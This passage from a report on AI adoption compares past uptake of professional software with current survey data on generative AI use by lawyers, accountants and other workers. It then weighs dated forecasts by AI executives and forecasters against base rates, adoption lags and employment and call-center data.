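| Law: predictive coding | By 2009 | — | 2012, by a US judge | By 2026 | Not by 2026 |
| Accounting: spreadsheet | — | 1979 | None needed | — | — |
| Accounting: generative AI in tax firms | — | 2022 | None needed | By 2026 | Not by 2026 |
| Radiology: computer-aided mammography | — | 1998 at the earliest | 1998, by the FDA | 2004–06 | By 2006 |
| Translation: machine drafts | 1954 | — | None needed | 2023–24 | 2025 |

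The table counts different things as "users" in each row: people in an e-discovery survey who use the software in all or most cases, tax professionals who say their firm uses generative AI, Medicare mammograms, and European translation businesses. The table leaves out the higher 2014 figure for translation, which came from a different sample.

Accounting has the poorest data on adoption dates. Most accountants must have started using spreadsheets long ago, but this report has no dated survey showing when. The last column would also have no date for the expert systems that the big audit firms abandoned.

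Estimates of how long adoption takes depend heavily on the starting date. Machine translation reached half of translation businesses 71 years after its first demonstration, but only nine years after Google switched to neural translation in 2016. For most of the 71 years the drafts weren't good enough, which largely explains the delay. Predictive coding reached a third of users about 14 years after a judge approved it, although it had done well in tests before the approval. Averaging the two periods would therefore combine time spent largely on improving the software with time lawyers took to adopt software that had already tested well.

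### How many people use generative AI at work

Surveys of generative AI give different results partly because they measure different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Large firms are more likely to adopt AI and employ more people, which explains some of the gap between the 18% and 78% figures.

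The longest consistent series on individuals is Bick, Blandin and Deming's (2026) *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The share of American workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33.3% in August 2024 to 45.2% in May 2026. Fewer (39.2%) had used it in the previous week, and workers used it for only 6.3% of all work hours, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The share of hours was 4.1% when the series began in late 2024. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* mentions one survey that found a fall in use at work, but Gallup's polls, like the series above, show a rise.

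The next table separates trying AI from using it regularly. The figures for all employees come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and, for 2025, Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Gallup asks about AI in general.

| Group | Have used it | Use it several times a week | Use it daily or in most work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employees, August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% (daily) |
| US employees, August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% (daily) |
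| Legal professionals, 2025 | Nearly 70% | 27% | — |
| Legal professionals, 2026 | 91% | 47% | 17.7% (all or most cases) |
| Tax firms, 2026 | 34% (firm uses it) | — | — |

The two legal figures for use several times a week are the most useful because they come from the same annual survey of law firm attorneys. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) also reports that 70% of these attorneys now use AI at least weekly. Lawyers are therefore ahead of the average worker in using AI, even though they were slow to adopt predictive coding.

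The 70% and 91% figures for having used generative AI come from different surveys, so the rise may not be real. The 70% comes from a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). The share was 31% a year earlier. The 2025 figure is for general tools such as ChatGPT, and ABA Journal's *AI usage among lawyers swells despite little governance and training* reports that only 42% used tools made for legal work. The 91% comes from a survey that Secretariat (2026), a consultancy, ran with an association of e-discovery specialists, and it counts anyone who used generative AI even once in the past year. The 17.7% comes from eDiscovery Today's survey.

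Adoption rates can differ greatly between firms and their staff. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), which surveyed more than 1,500 professionals in law, tax, risk and government, found that 40% said their organizations used generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier. The share was 41% in law firms and 34% in tax firms. More than half of the respondents used public tools such as ChatGPT for work. In a later Thomson Reuters survey, 34% said they used AI tools their organization had not approved, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap Between AI* (2026). Unlike radiologists, who couldn't use detection software until someone had bought it, lawyers can use a chatbot even if their firm has no license.

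Nearly all of the largest law firms have bought AI tools. *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology said that in 2025 they had used AI tools made for legal work. This figure doesn't show how many lawyers at each firm used them. Companies' own litigation departments are further along than the average law firm, but their use of AI is growing slowly. *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks* (Basu, 2026) puts their use of customized generative AI at 64%, up three points in a year.

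The evidence for accountants is thin. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 69% of the tax and accounting professionals who already used generative AI used it for tax research, and 53% used it to prepare tax returns. Across all professions in the survey, 82% of users used it at least weekly. These figures are more likely too high than too low, because Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers and accountants, and people who like AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

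### Whether generative AI is spreading faster

The logistic formula gives a growth rate for each tool, which lets readers compare how quickly different tools are adopted. All the estimates in this table assume that everyone will eventually use the tool.

| Tool and measure | Change in use | Implied time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of US factory power | 50% to 80%, 1919–29 | 32 years |
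| Computer-aided detection, Medicare mammograms | 4.8% to 74%, 2001–08 | 8 years |
| Predictive coding, routine use | 31.1% to 34.4%, 2021–26 | 147 years |
| Machine translation, European translation businesses | 30% to 50%, 2023–25 | 10 years |
| Generative AI, any use by US workers | 33.3% to 45.2%, 2024–26 | 15 years |
| AI, daily use by US employees | 10% to 16%, 2025–26 | 8 years |
| AI, use by law firm attorneys three or more times a week | 27% to 47%, 2025–26 | 5 years |

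The last two rows are based on a single year's change and could look different next year. Even the 15-year figure depends on the starting point. Use dipped to 31.0% in late 2024, and measuring from then gives 11 years. Still, lawyers are clearly adopting AI much faster than they adopted predictive coding. American workers as a whole are adopting generative AI no faster than radiologists adopted detection software when Medicare was paying them extra for it.

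Generative AI spread much faster at first. A third of American workers were using it less than two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while detection software took at least six years from approval to be used on a third of mammograms. Generative AI's growth must have slowed after that, because at the pace since August 2024, going from 10% to 33% of workers would have taken about five years.

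The comparison with the personal computer is the fairest, because Bick and his co-authors modeled their question on one that the US Census Bureau asked about computers between 1984 and 2003. An early version of their paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concluded that generative AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer, counting any use at all and measuring from each technology's first mass-market product. The version published in 2026 concluded that it had spread faster.

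Epoch AI argues that AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. Extending its trend for household technologies to 2022 would predict that a new technology takes about eight years to reach 10% of Americans and ten and a half to reach 30%. By its estimate, ChatGPT took just under two years to reach 10% of Americans as weekly users and about six months more to reach 30%. Households had to buy a microwave oven, while ChatGPT is free and runs on devices people already own. This difference is a good reason to expect faster adoption, but it also means that having a ChatGPT account shows much less commitment than owning a microwave.

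Arvind Narayanan made this objection in 2024, when the first surveys appeared. He called the pace "glacial" compared with what AI's promoters had predicted, and pointed out that someone who had asked ChatGPT for one limerick in a month counted as a user. He said people who had spent thousands of dollars on an early computer used it more than once a month (Fortune, 2024). He is probably right about the computers, although the surveys described here don't report how many hours people used them.

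Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. A company can now deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they write that "deployment is not diffusion". Diffusion depends on how many people use the capability, for how long and for what. For example, almost a year after the first "thinking" model was released, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they expect the later stages, in which people change their habits and institutions change their rules, to stay slow however capable the models become.

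The most detailed evidence on depth of adoption mostly supports them. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed, and which of those they used generative AI for. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In about four-fifths of occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI. The task with the highest adoption was reading documents to gather technical information, for which 61% of the workers who performed it used AI.

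This finding also leaves room for rapid growth. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users applied the software to more tasks, and that people whose jobs included a task well suited to it were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. They suggest that people need to learn to use it only once. If so, many of today's occasional users have already done most of that learning and could become heavy users without their employers changing anything. Gallup's figures fit this, since daily use grew by 60% in a year while any use grew by 18%.

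How firms work is changing more slowly. In Gallup's May 2026 poll, only 14% of employees at organizations that had introduced AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. In 2025, 29% of Thomson Reuters' respondents expected generative AI to be central to their workflow within a year. A year later, the share who said it was central had risen by three percentage points. Asked in the company's later survey why AI strategies stall, 47% of professionals said the tools were not yet in place and 43% said nobody had trained people to work in the new way. Most of these firms have so far added AI to the way they already worked, much as factory owners once attached electric motors to their old shafts.

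## How far to discount current forecasts of AI uptake

Firms have been slow to reorganize around AI, but several of the people who build it expect office work to change drastically within a few years. It is too early to score these forecasts, but past cases can help readers estimate how likely each forecast is to come true, provided its claim is clear.

### Three forecasts with dates

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Deadline | Type of claim |
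|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | February 2026 | AI fully automates most tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers | February to August 2027 | Adoption, or perhaps only capability |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Displacement |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work | End of 2027 | Capability |

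Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made his forecast in a *Financial Times* interview. He predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, which is a claim about capability. He then named lawyers and accountants and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. Taken literally, that is a claim about adoption, because a task is not fully automated while people still do it.

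Neither sentence mentions job losses, and both say "most", but the headline of Fortune's report, *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026), was about "all white-collar work". In June Suleyman said that AI would automate mundane tasks over the next 18 months and would not take over white-collar jobs. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) treats this as a reversal. It is partly a clarification, since Suleyman had always spoken of tasks, but automating mundane tasks is a much smaller change than automating most tasks.

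Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His forecast in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) is about displacement, and he named law and finance among the fields at risk. He said "could" and gave no probability. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Fortune, 2026). That doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, because it runs to 2030.

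Amodei's forecast may be getting easier to satisfy. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) describes a warning that AI could replace "some" entry-level office jobs within five years. Five years from November 2026 would end in late 2031, and "some" is a much weaker claim than the half in his 2025 forecast. The 2025 version is therefore the better test of his accuracy.

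Anthropic has also outlined what could happen to American jobs at three levels of AI disruption. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, reports these scenarios under a headline that puts the loss within four years. A scenario counts as a forecast only when someone has estimated how likely it is.

The AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, made the most precise of the three forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption may already be in doubt. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model over safety concerns, though a short delay might not count as substantial. The forecasts concern only what AI will be able to do,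 so even if AI could do all of an accountant's work in December 2027, accounting firms might carry on much as before.

The group has erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. A year of predicted progress therefore took 16 to 18 months, or 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as predicted. By Hinton's own estimate, the ratio for his forecast about radiologists was about 3.

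The group then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the speed of progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in their scenario. Less than three months before, even the member who expected the fastest progress had given this less than a 4% chance.

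### Starting from a base rate

A forecast is evidence, but readers should weigh it against how often such things happen. In an invented set of 1,000 cases, software took over most of a profession's work within five years in 100 of them, so the base rate is 10%. A prominent person had predicted this in 40% of the cases where it happened and in 20% of the cases where it didn't. That makes 40 correct predictions and 180 false alarms, so 18% of the predictions came true.

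The same calculation is shorter with odds:

$$\text{odds after the forecast} = \text{odds before} \times L$$

Here *L*, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often people make the forecast when it will come true than when it won't. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. If *L* is 2, the forecast doubles those odds to 2 to 9, which is again 18%. Hearing the forecast should nearly double the reader's estimate, but the event is still unlikely.

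| Base rate | *L* = 1 | *L* = 2 | *L* = 5 | *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 6% | 13% | 24% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| 15% | 15% | 26% | 47% | 64% |

If someone predicts a revolution every year, whatever the evidence, their forecast has a likelihood ratio of 1 and readers can ignore it. Suleyman and Amodei run businesses that sell AI and would have some reason to call it powerful even if it weren't, which brings the ratios for their forecasts closer to 1. Amodei's warning is less obviously good for business, since it could lead to regulation.

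The AI Futures Project sells no AI and changes its dates when the evidence changes, so its forecasts probably deserve a higher ratio. But in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member moved a forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and dates that move by more than a year within a few months can't be very reliable.

When several chief executives make the same forecast, the second and third add little new information, because chief executives read the same test results and hear each other's predictions. Angelo also mentions Jim Farley, the head of Ford, who said that AI would halve the number of white-collar jobs in the United States. If three such forecasts were independent and each doubled the odds, they would raise a 10% chance to 47%. Because they overlap, the increase should be smaller.

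The nearest base rate for Amodei's forecast in the employment records is 3%, the share of American occupations that lost half or more of their jobs per decade between 1999 and 2018. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises that to 6%, and even a ratio of 10 raises it to only 24%. The 3% may be too high, because Amodei allowed half as much time and was talking about many occupations at once. It may be too low, because he meant only entry-level jobs, which firms can cut by not replacing people who are promoted or leave.

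It is easy to apply this correction twice. The success rates of published forecasts, such as the roughly 35% that Mullins found, already describe only cases in which someone made a forecast. Starting from 35% and then doubling the odds because an expert made the forecast gives 52%, which counts the expert's opinion twice.

### Adding the wait after capability

A base rate ignores what is known about a particular technology. The other correction starts from the date when AI will be good enough and adds time for adoption. Suppose AI will be able to do a job in two years, and most firms in the profession will adopt it after a further wait that averages eight years. The chance of adoption within five years is then the chance that this wait lasts three years or less.

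If the chance of adoption is the same in every year after AI becomes capable, the wait follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution, and

$$P = 1 - e^{-(T-c)/m}$$

where *T* is the number of years until the deadline, *c* the number until AI is capable and *m* the average wait after that. With a deadline in five years, three years remain for adoption, and the chance is 1 − *e*^(−3/8), or 31%. If the average wait is two years instead of eight, the chance is 78%.

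| AI becomes capable | Average wait of 2 years | Average wait of 8 years | Average wait of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 92% | 46% | 28% |
| In 2 years | 78% | 31% | 18% |
| In 4 years | 39% | 12% | 6% |

Two people who agree completely about the technology can therefore disagree by 60 percentage points about its adoption. In the middle row, bringing capability forward by two years raises adoption from 31% to 46%, while cutting the average wait from eight years to two instead raises it to 78%.

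It is unclear from past cases which column to use. Predictive coding had not reached most users 14 years after a judge approved it, which fits the last column. Radiologists used computer-aided detection on most Medicare mammograms within eight years of its approval, but Medicare paid extra for its use. Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, almost half of law firm attorneys were using AI several times a week, although this is a much lower standard than having AI do most of their work.

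The same arithmetic applies to current forecasts. The AI Futures Project gives AI able to do all white-collar work about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which would leave firms four years to adopt it by the end of 2031. If that estimate is right, the chance that the AI arrives by the end of 2027 and most firms adopt it by the end of 2031 is 20% if the average wait for adoption is eight years, and 43% if it is two. Both figures are a little low, because AI could also arrive in 2028 or later and still leave time for adoption. The length of the wait affects the result more than the group's uncertainty about capability does, since using the group's low and high figures of 35% and 65% with an eight-year average wait gives 14% and 26%.

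Suleyman's forecast is less likely to come true if it is about adoption. Even if AI could already do most of lawyers' and accountants' tasks on the day he spoke, the chance of adoption within 18 months would be 53% if adoption took two years on average, and 17% if it took eight.

The exponential formula also overstates early adoption, mainly when the average wait is long. It gives firms that have not yet adopted a tool the same chance of doing so every year, but firms usually have to buy a tool before they can reorganize their work around it. If each of those two steps takes four years on average, the chance of completing both within three years is 17%, compared with 31% under the exponential formula with the same eight-year average. If each step takes one year on average, the chance is 80%, almost the same as the exponential formula gives for a two-year average.

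Published forecasts can vary widely with the assumed speed of adoption. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to find new kinds of jobs. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how quickly firms adopt automation and how that affects the demand for labor.

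### Reasons to expect a shorter wait

One general tool can now do work that used to require many narrow ones. Most radiology software detects only one condition, but a law firm can use one language model to search documents, draft contracts and summarize depositions. The firm has to review the software's security once, and its lawyers have to learn only one program.

The new tools also need no special equipment, unlike the first mammography software. Confidentiality is a greater obstacle for lawyers and doctors, but it is shrinking. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Amazon's cloud business began offering Claude for use on customers' own premises in December 2026. This should help organizations that won't send clients' files to an outside company.

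AI agents can finish long tasks, while a program that marks a suspicious spot on a scan or ranks documents saves a professional only part of one step and adds the work of checking its output. An agent that collects a client's records, prepares a tax return and lists the doubtful items could save an accountant most of the hours, leaving only the result to check. Angelo reports that software companies' shares fell sharply in early 2026 after Anthropic and OpenAI announced agents for businesses, which implies that many investors expected firms to use them.

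The most novel argument is that AI can help with its own adoption. Many expert systems of the 1980s fell out of use because the people who could update their rules had left. A model that can write software can connect itself to a firm's old database, rewrite its instructions when the law changes and train the staff. Suleyman expects that creating a custom model will become as easy as writing a blog. If he is right, this slow and expensive work would get faster as the technology improved, which did not happen with electric motors.

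AI companies themselves provide some evidence for this. In February 2026 Angelo could still cite a METR study in which software developers took 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools. Nine months later, METR attributed most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to AI. But an AI company is close to the ideal customer for AI tools. Its staff understand them, it can test most of the output automatically, and no regulator requires a licensed person to sign the code.

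Earlier enthusiasts also had reasons to think their technology was different. IBM's Watson, for example, was supposed to work in both medicine and law. The argument is much stronger for language models because they do perform well across many subjects. That is a reason to assume an average wait of less than eight years for tools that individuals can start using by themselves, but a weaker reason to do so for work that someone has to sign.

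### Reasons to keep the discount

Liability and licensing slow adoption because professionals sell responsibility as well as labor. A British auditor remains accountable for an audit no matter how much of it software did, and Medicare won't pay for a scan that no physician has read. Even if an AI makes fewer mistakes than a person, there still has to be someone a client can sue or a regulator can punish. Courts and legislatures could change these rules, but they would normally want evidence from practice first, which takes years to collect.

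Such rules are a strong reason to doubt that lawyers' and accountants' tasks will be "fully automated" by August 2027. They do less to protect jobs, as iKang showed when it cut some of its radiologists' jobs.

Hourly billing can also delay adoption. In a hypothetical case, a lawyer spends 10 hours on a contract at $400 an hour, and the client pays $4,000. If AI cuts the work to 4 hours, the firm earns only $1,600. A firm that charges a fixed $4,000 would keep its income and have six hours free for other clients. Billing should therefore slow adoption most where firms charge by the hour and clients can't easily change firms, and less where firms charge a fixed price, as many accountants do for tax returns. The effect also weakens once competitors offer the cheaper service.

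Forecasters may also misunderstand the jobs they write about. O'Connor (2026), in *A meeting a day keeps the robots away*, argues that people who predict early automation of white-collar work underrate what other people's jobs involve. Hinton has given a similar explanation for his own mistake. This objection is stronger against predictions about whole jobs than against those about particular tasks.

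Any single figure calls for caution because there are so few past cases. If one of eight comparable tools had reached most of its profession within five years, the base rate would be 12.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to just over 50%. The small sample still doesn't justify ignoring the record. People who want a smaller discount can fairly say that so few cases prove little, but they have even fewer cases of general AI transforming a licensed profession.

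### The missing white-collar jobs

By 2026 there was enough employment data to look for early signs of displacement. A November report by two American employment groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the actual number as about 31.9 million and the expected number as 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

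The contrast with the rest of the economy is striking, but the gap of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that growth would have continued at its old rate. If annual growth would have been 0.2 percentage points lower anyway over the seven years after 2019, for example because of an aging population, the gap would be nearly a third smaller.

The timing also makes it hard to blame AI for all the decline. White-collar employment began to fall only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had done more than try it. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The Burning Glass Institute is less cautious in the report's subtitle, which begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

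Better evidence for an effect of AI comes from job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while it hardly changed across the economy as a whole. Comparing industries partly removes the effect of a weak job market. But industries that use a lot of AI, such as technology, may also have hired unusually many beginners in 2021 and 2022, which would raise the average and make the drop look larger. Even if AI caused the whole drop, 3% to 8% is far less than Amodei's figure of half.

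Workers' and employers' reports imply very different numbers of jobs lost to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023 and about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. If 3% held for all 170 million American jobs, it would mean about 5 million losses. Employers attributed only about 55,000 job cuts to AI in 2025, according to figures Angelo cites. Workers may not know why they lost their jobs, and employers may give other reasons for cuts or name AI to impress investors. Neither source can count graduates who were never hired.

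AI may affect pay before it affects employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude. In the occupations that used it most, they report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest among low-paid workers, and top earners, who include most radiologists and many lawyers, showed no significant effect. The method assumes that wages in high-use occupations would otherwise have moved with wages in other occupations, which is uncertain so soon after the pandemic. But the result resembles the experience of translators, many of whom kept working as their rates fell.

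### Call centers as an early test

AI should displace workers earlier in call centers than in law or accounting. Call center agents need no license, employers measure their output closely, and many do little besides answer calls. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 with a human agent and pennies with AI.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that the world's call centers employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show a fall from a year earlier, and the latest fall is the steepest. In middle-income countries, call center employment rose and fell with other office work until ChatGPT appeared. Since then it has stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing.

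That comparison makes a general economic slowdown an unlikely explanation for the decline in those countries. It doesn't rule out causes specific to call centers, such as companies moving customers to apps and web forms without AI. Revelio Labs says only that the decline "coincided with the rise of AI chatbots", and its data can't show that chatbots caused it.

Figures from the Philippines seem to contradict this. Fortune cites industry data, collected by the economist Torsten Slok, showing that call center employment there rose every year from 2016 to 2025, nearly doubling to 2 million. Slok argues that AI displacement would show up first in countries like the Philippines. But The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) gives a similar total, 1.9 million, for the whole information technology and business services industry, which includes much more than call centers.

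Both trends could also be real. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in rich countries, and companies there may be moving the remaining work abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI makes it easier to trade labor across countries when it removes language barriers. AI could then reduce jobs in Ohio while adding them in Manila. Slok's data also end in 2025, before the steepest part of the global decline.

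In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in the latest count given by Contact Center Pipeline (2026). DMG Consulting, which advises call centers, says that firms that cut staff in expectation of automation are now quietly rehiring. It also cites a Gartner survey from December 2025 in which only 20% of customer service leaders had cut jobs because of AI.

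If AI caused the whole global decline, it removed about one in 19 call center jobs in under three years. The effect is growing, but it is small for an occupation with so few obstacles to automation. It would be surprising if licensed professions lost half of their junior jobs much sooner than call centers do.

### Why one discount is not enough

Halving every AI company forecast, as some readers do after seeing a history of failed predictions, doesn't work because some claims need a larger discount than others. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to each of three claims about accounting by 2031: AI will be able to do most of the work, most firms will use it that way, and a quarter of the jobs will disappear. Suppose also that each outcome requires the one before it, and that the real chances are 80% for capability, 40% for adoption if AI is capable, and 25% for job losses that large if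 firms adopt it. The overall chances are then 80%, 32% and 8%. Halving the forecasts gives 45% for each claim, which is too low for capability and too high for adoption and job losses.

| Claim | Forecaster | After halving | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 90% | 45% | 80% |
| Adoption | 90% | 45% | 32% |
| Displacement | 90% | 45% | 8% |

Halving the forecasts makes the reader far too skeptical about the technology and still far too worried about jobs. The real chances fall from capability to adoption to large job losses, because adoption requires capability and large job losses normally require adoption. Large job losses also require that demand for accounting doesn't grow enough to use up the hours saved.

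Forecasts of AI capability may even need to be raised rather than discounted. Forecasters in 2022 were much too pessimistic about AI in mathematics, and the AI Futures Project's most recent forecast of AI's effect on research was too slow. Discounting those forecasts because lawyers had been slow to adopt predictive coding would have made them less accurate. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% therefore needs no automatic discount, although it depends heavily on one estimate about one company. Suleyman's forecast needs a very large discount if it means that firms will have handed over most of their work to AI by August 2027, and a much smaller one if it means only that AI will be able to do that work.

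Employers can occasionally cut jobs before they adopt AI to do the work. The companies that dismissed call center staff and then rehired them acted on a forecast of what AI would do. A law firm that believes Amodei might likewise stop hiring graduates in 2027, before its software can do their work. Employment records would then show a loss of junior jobs that looked like proof that he was right.
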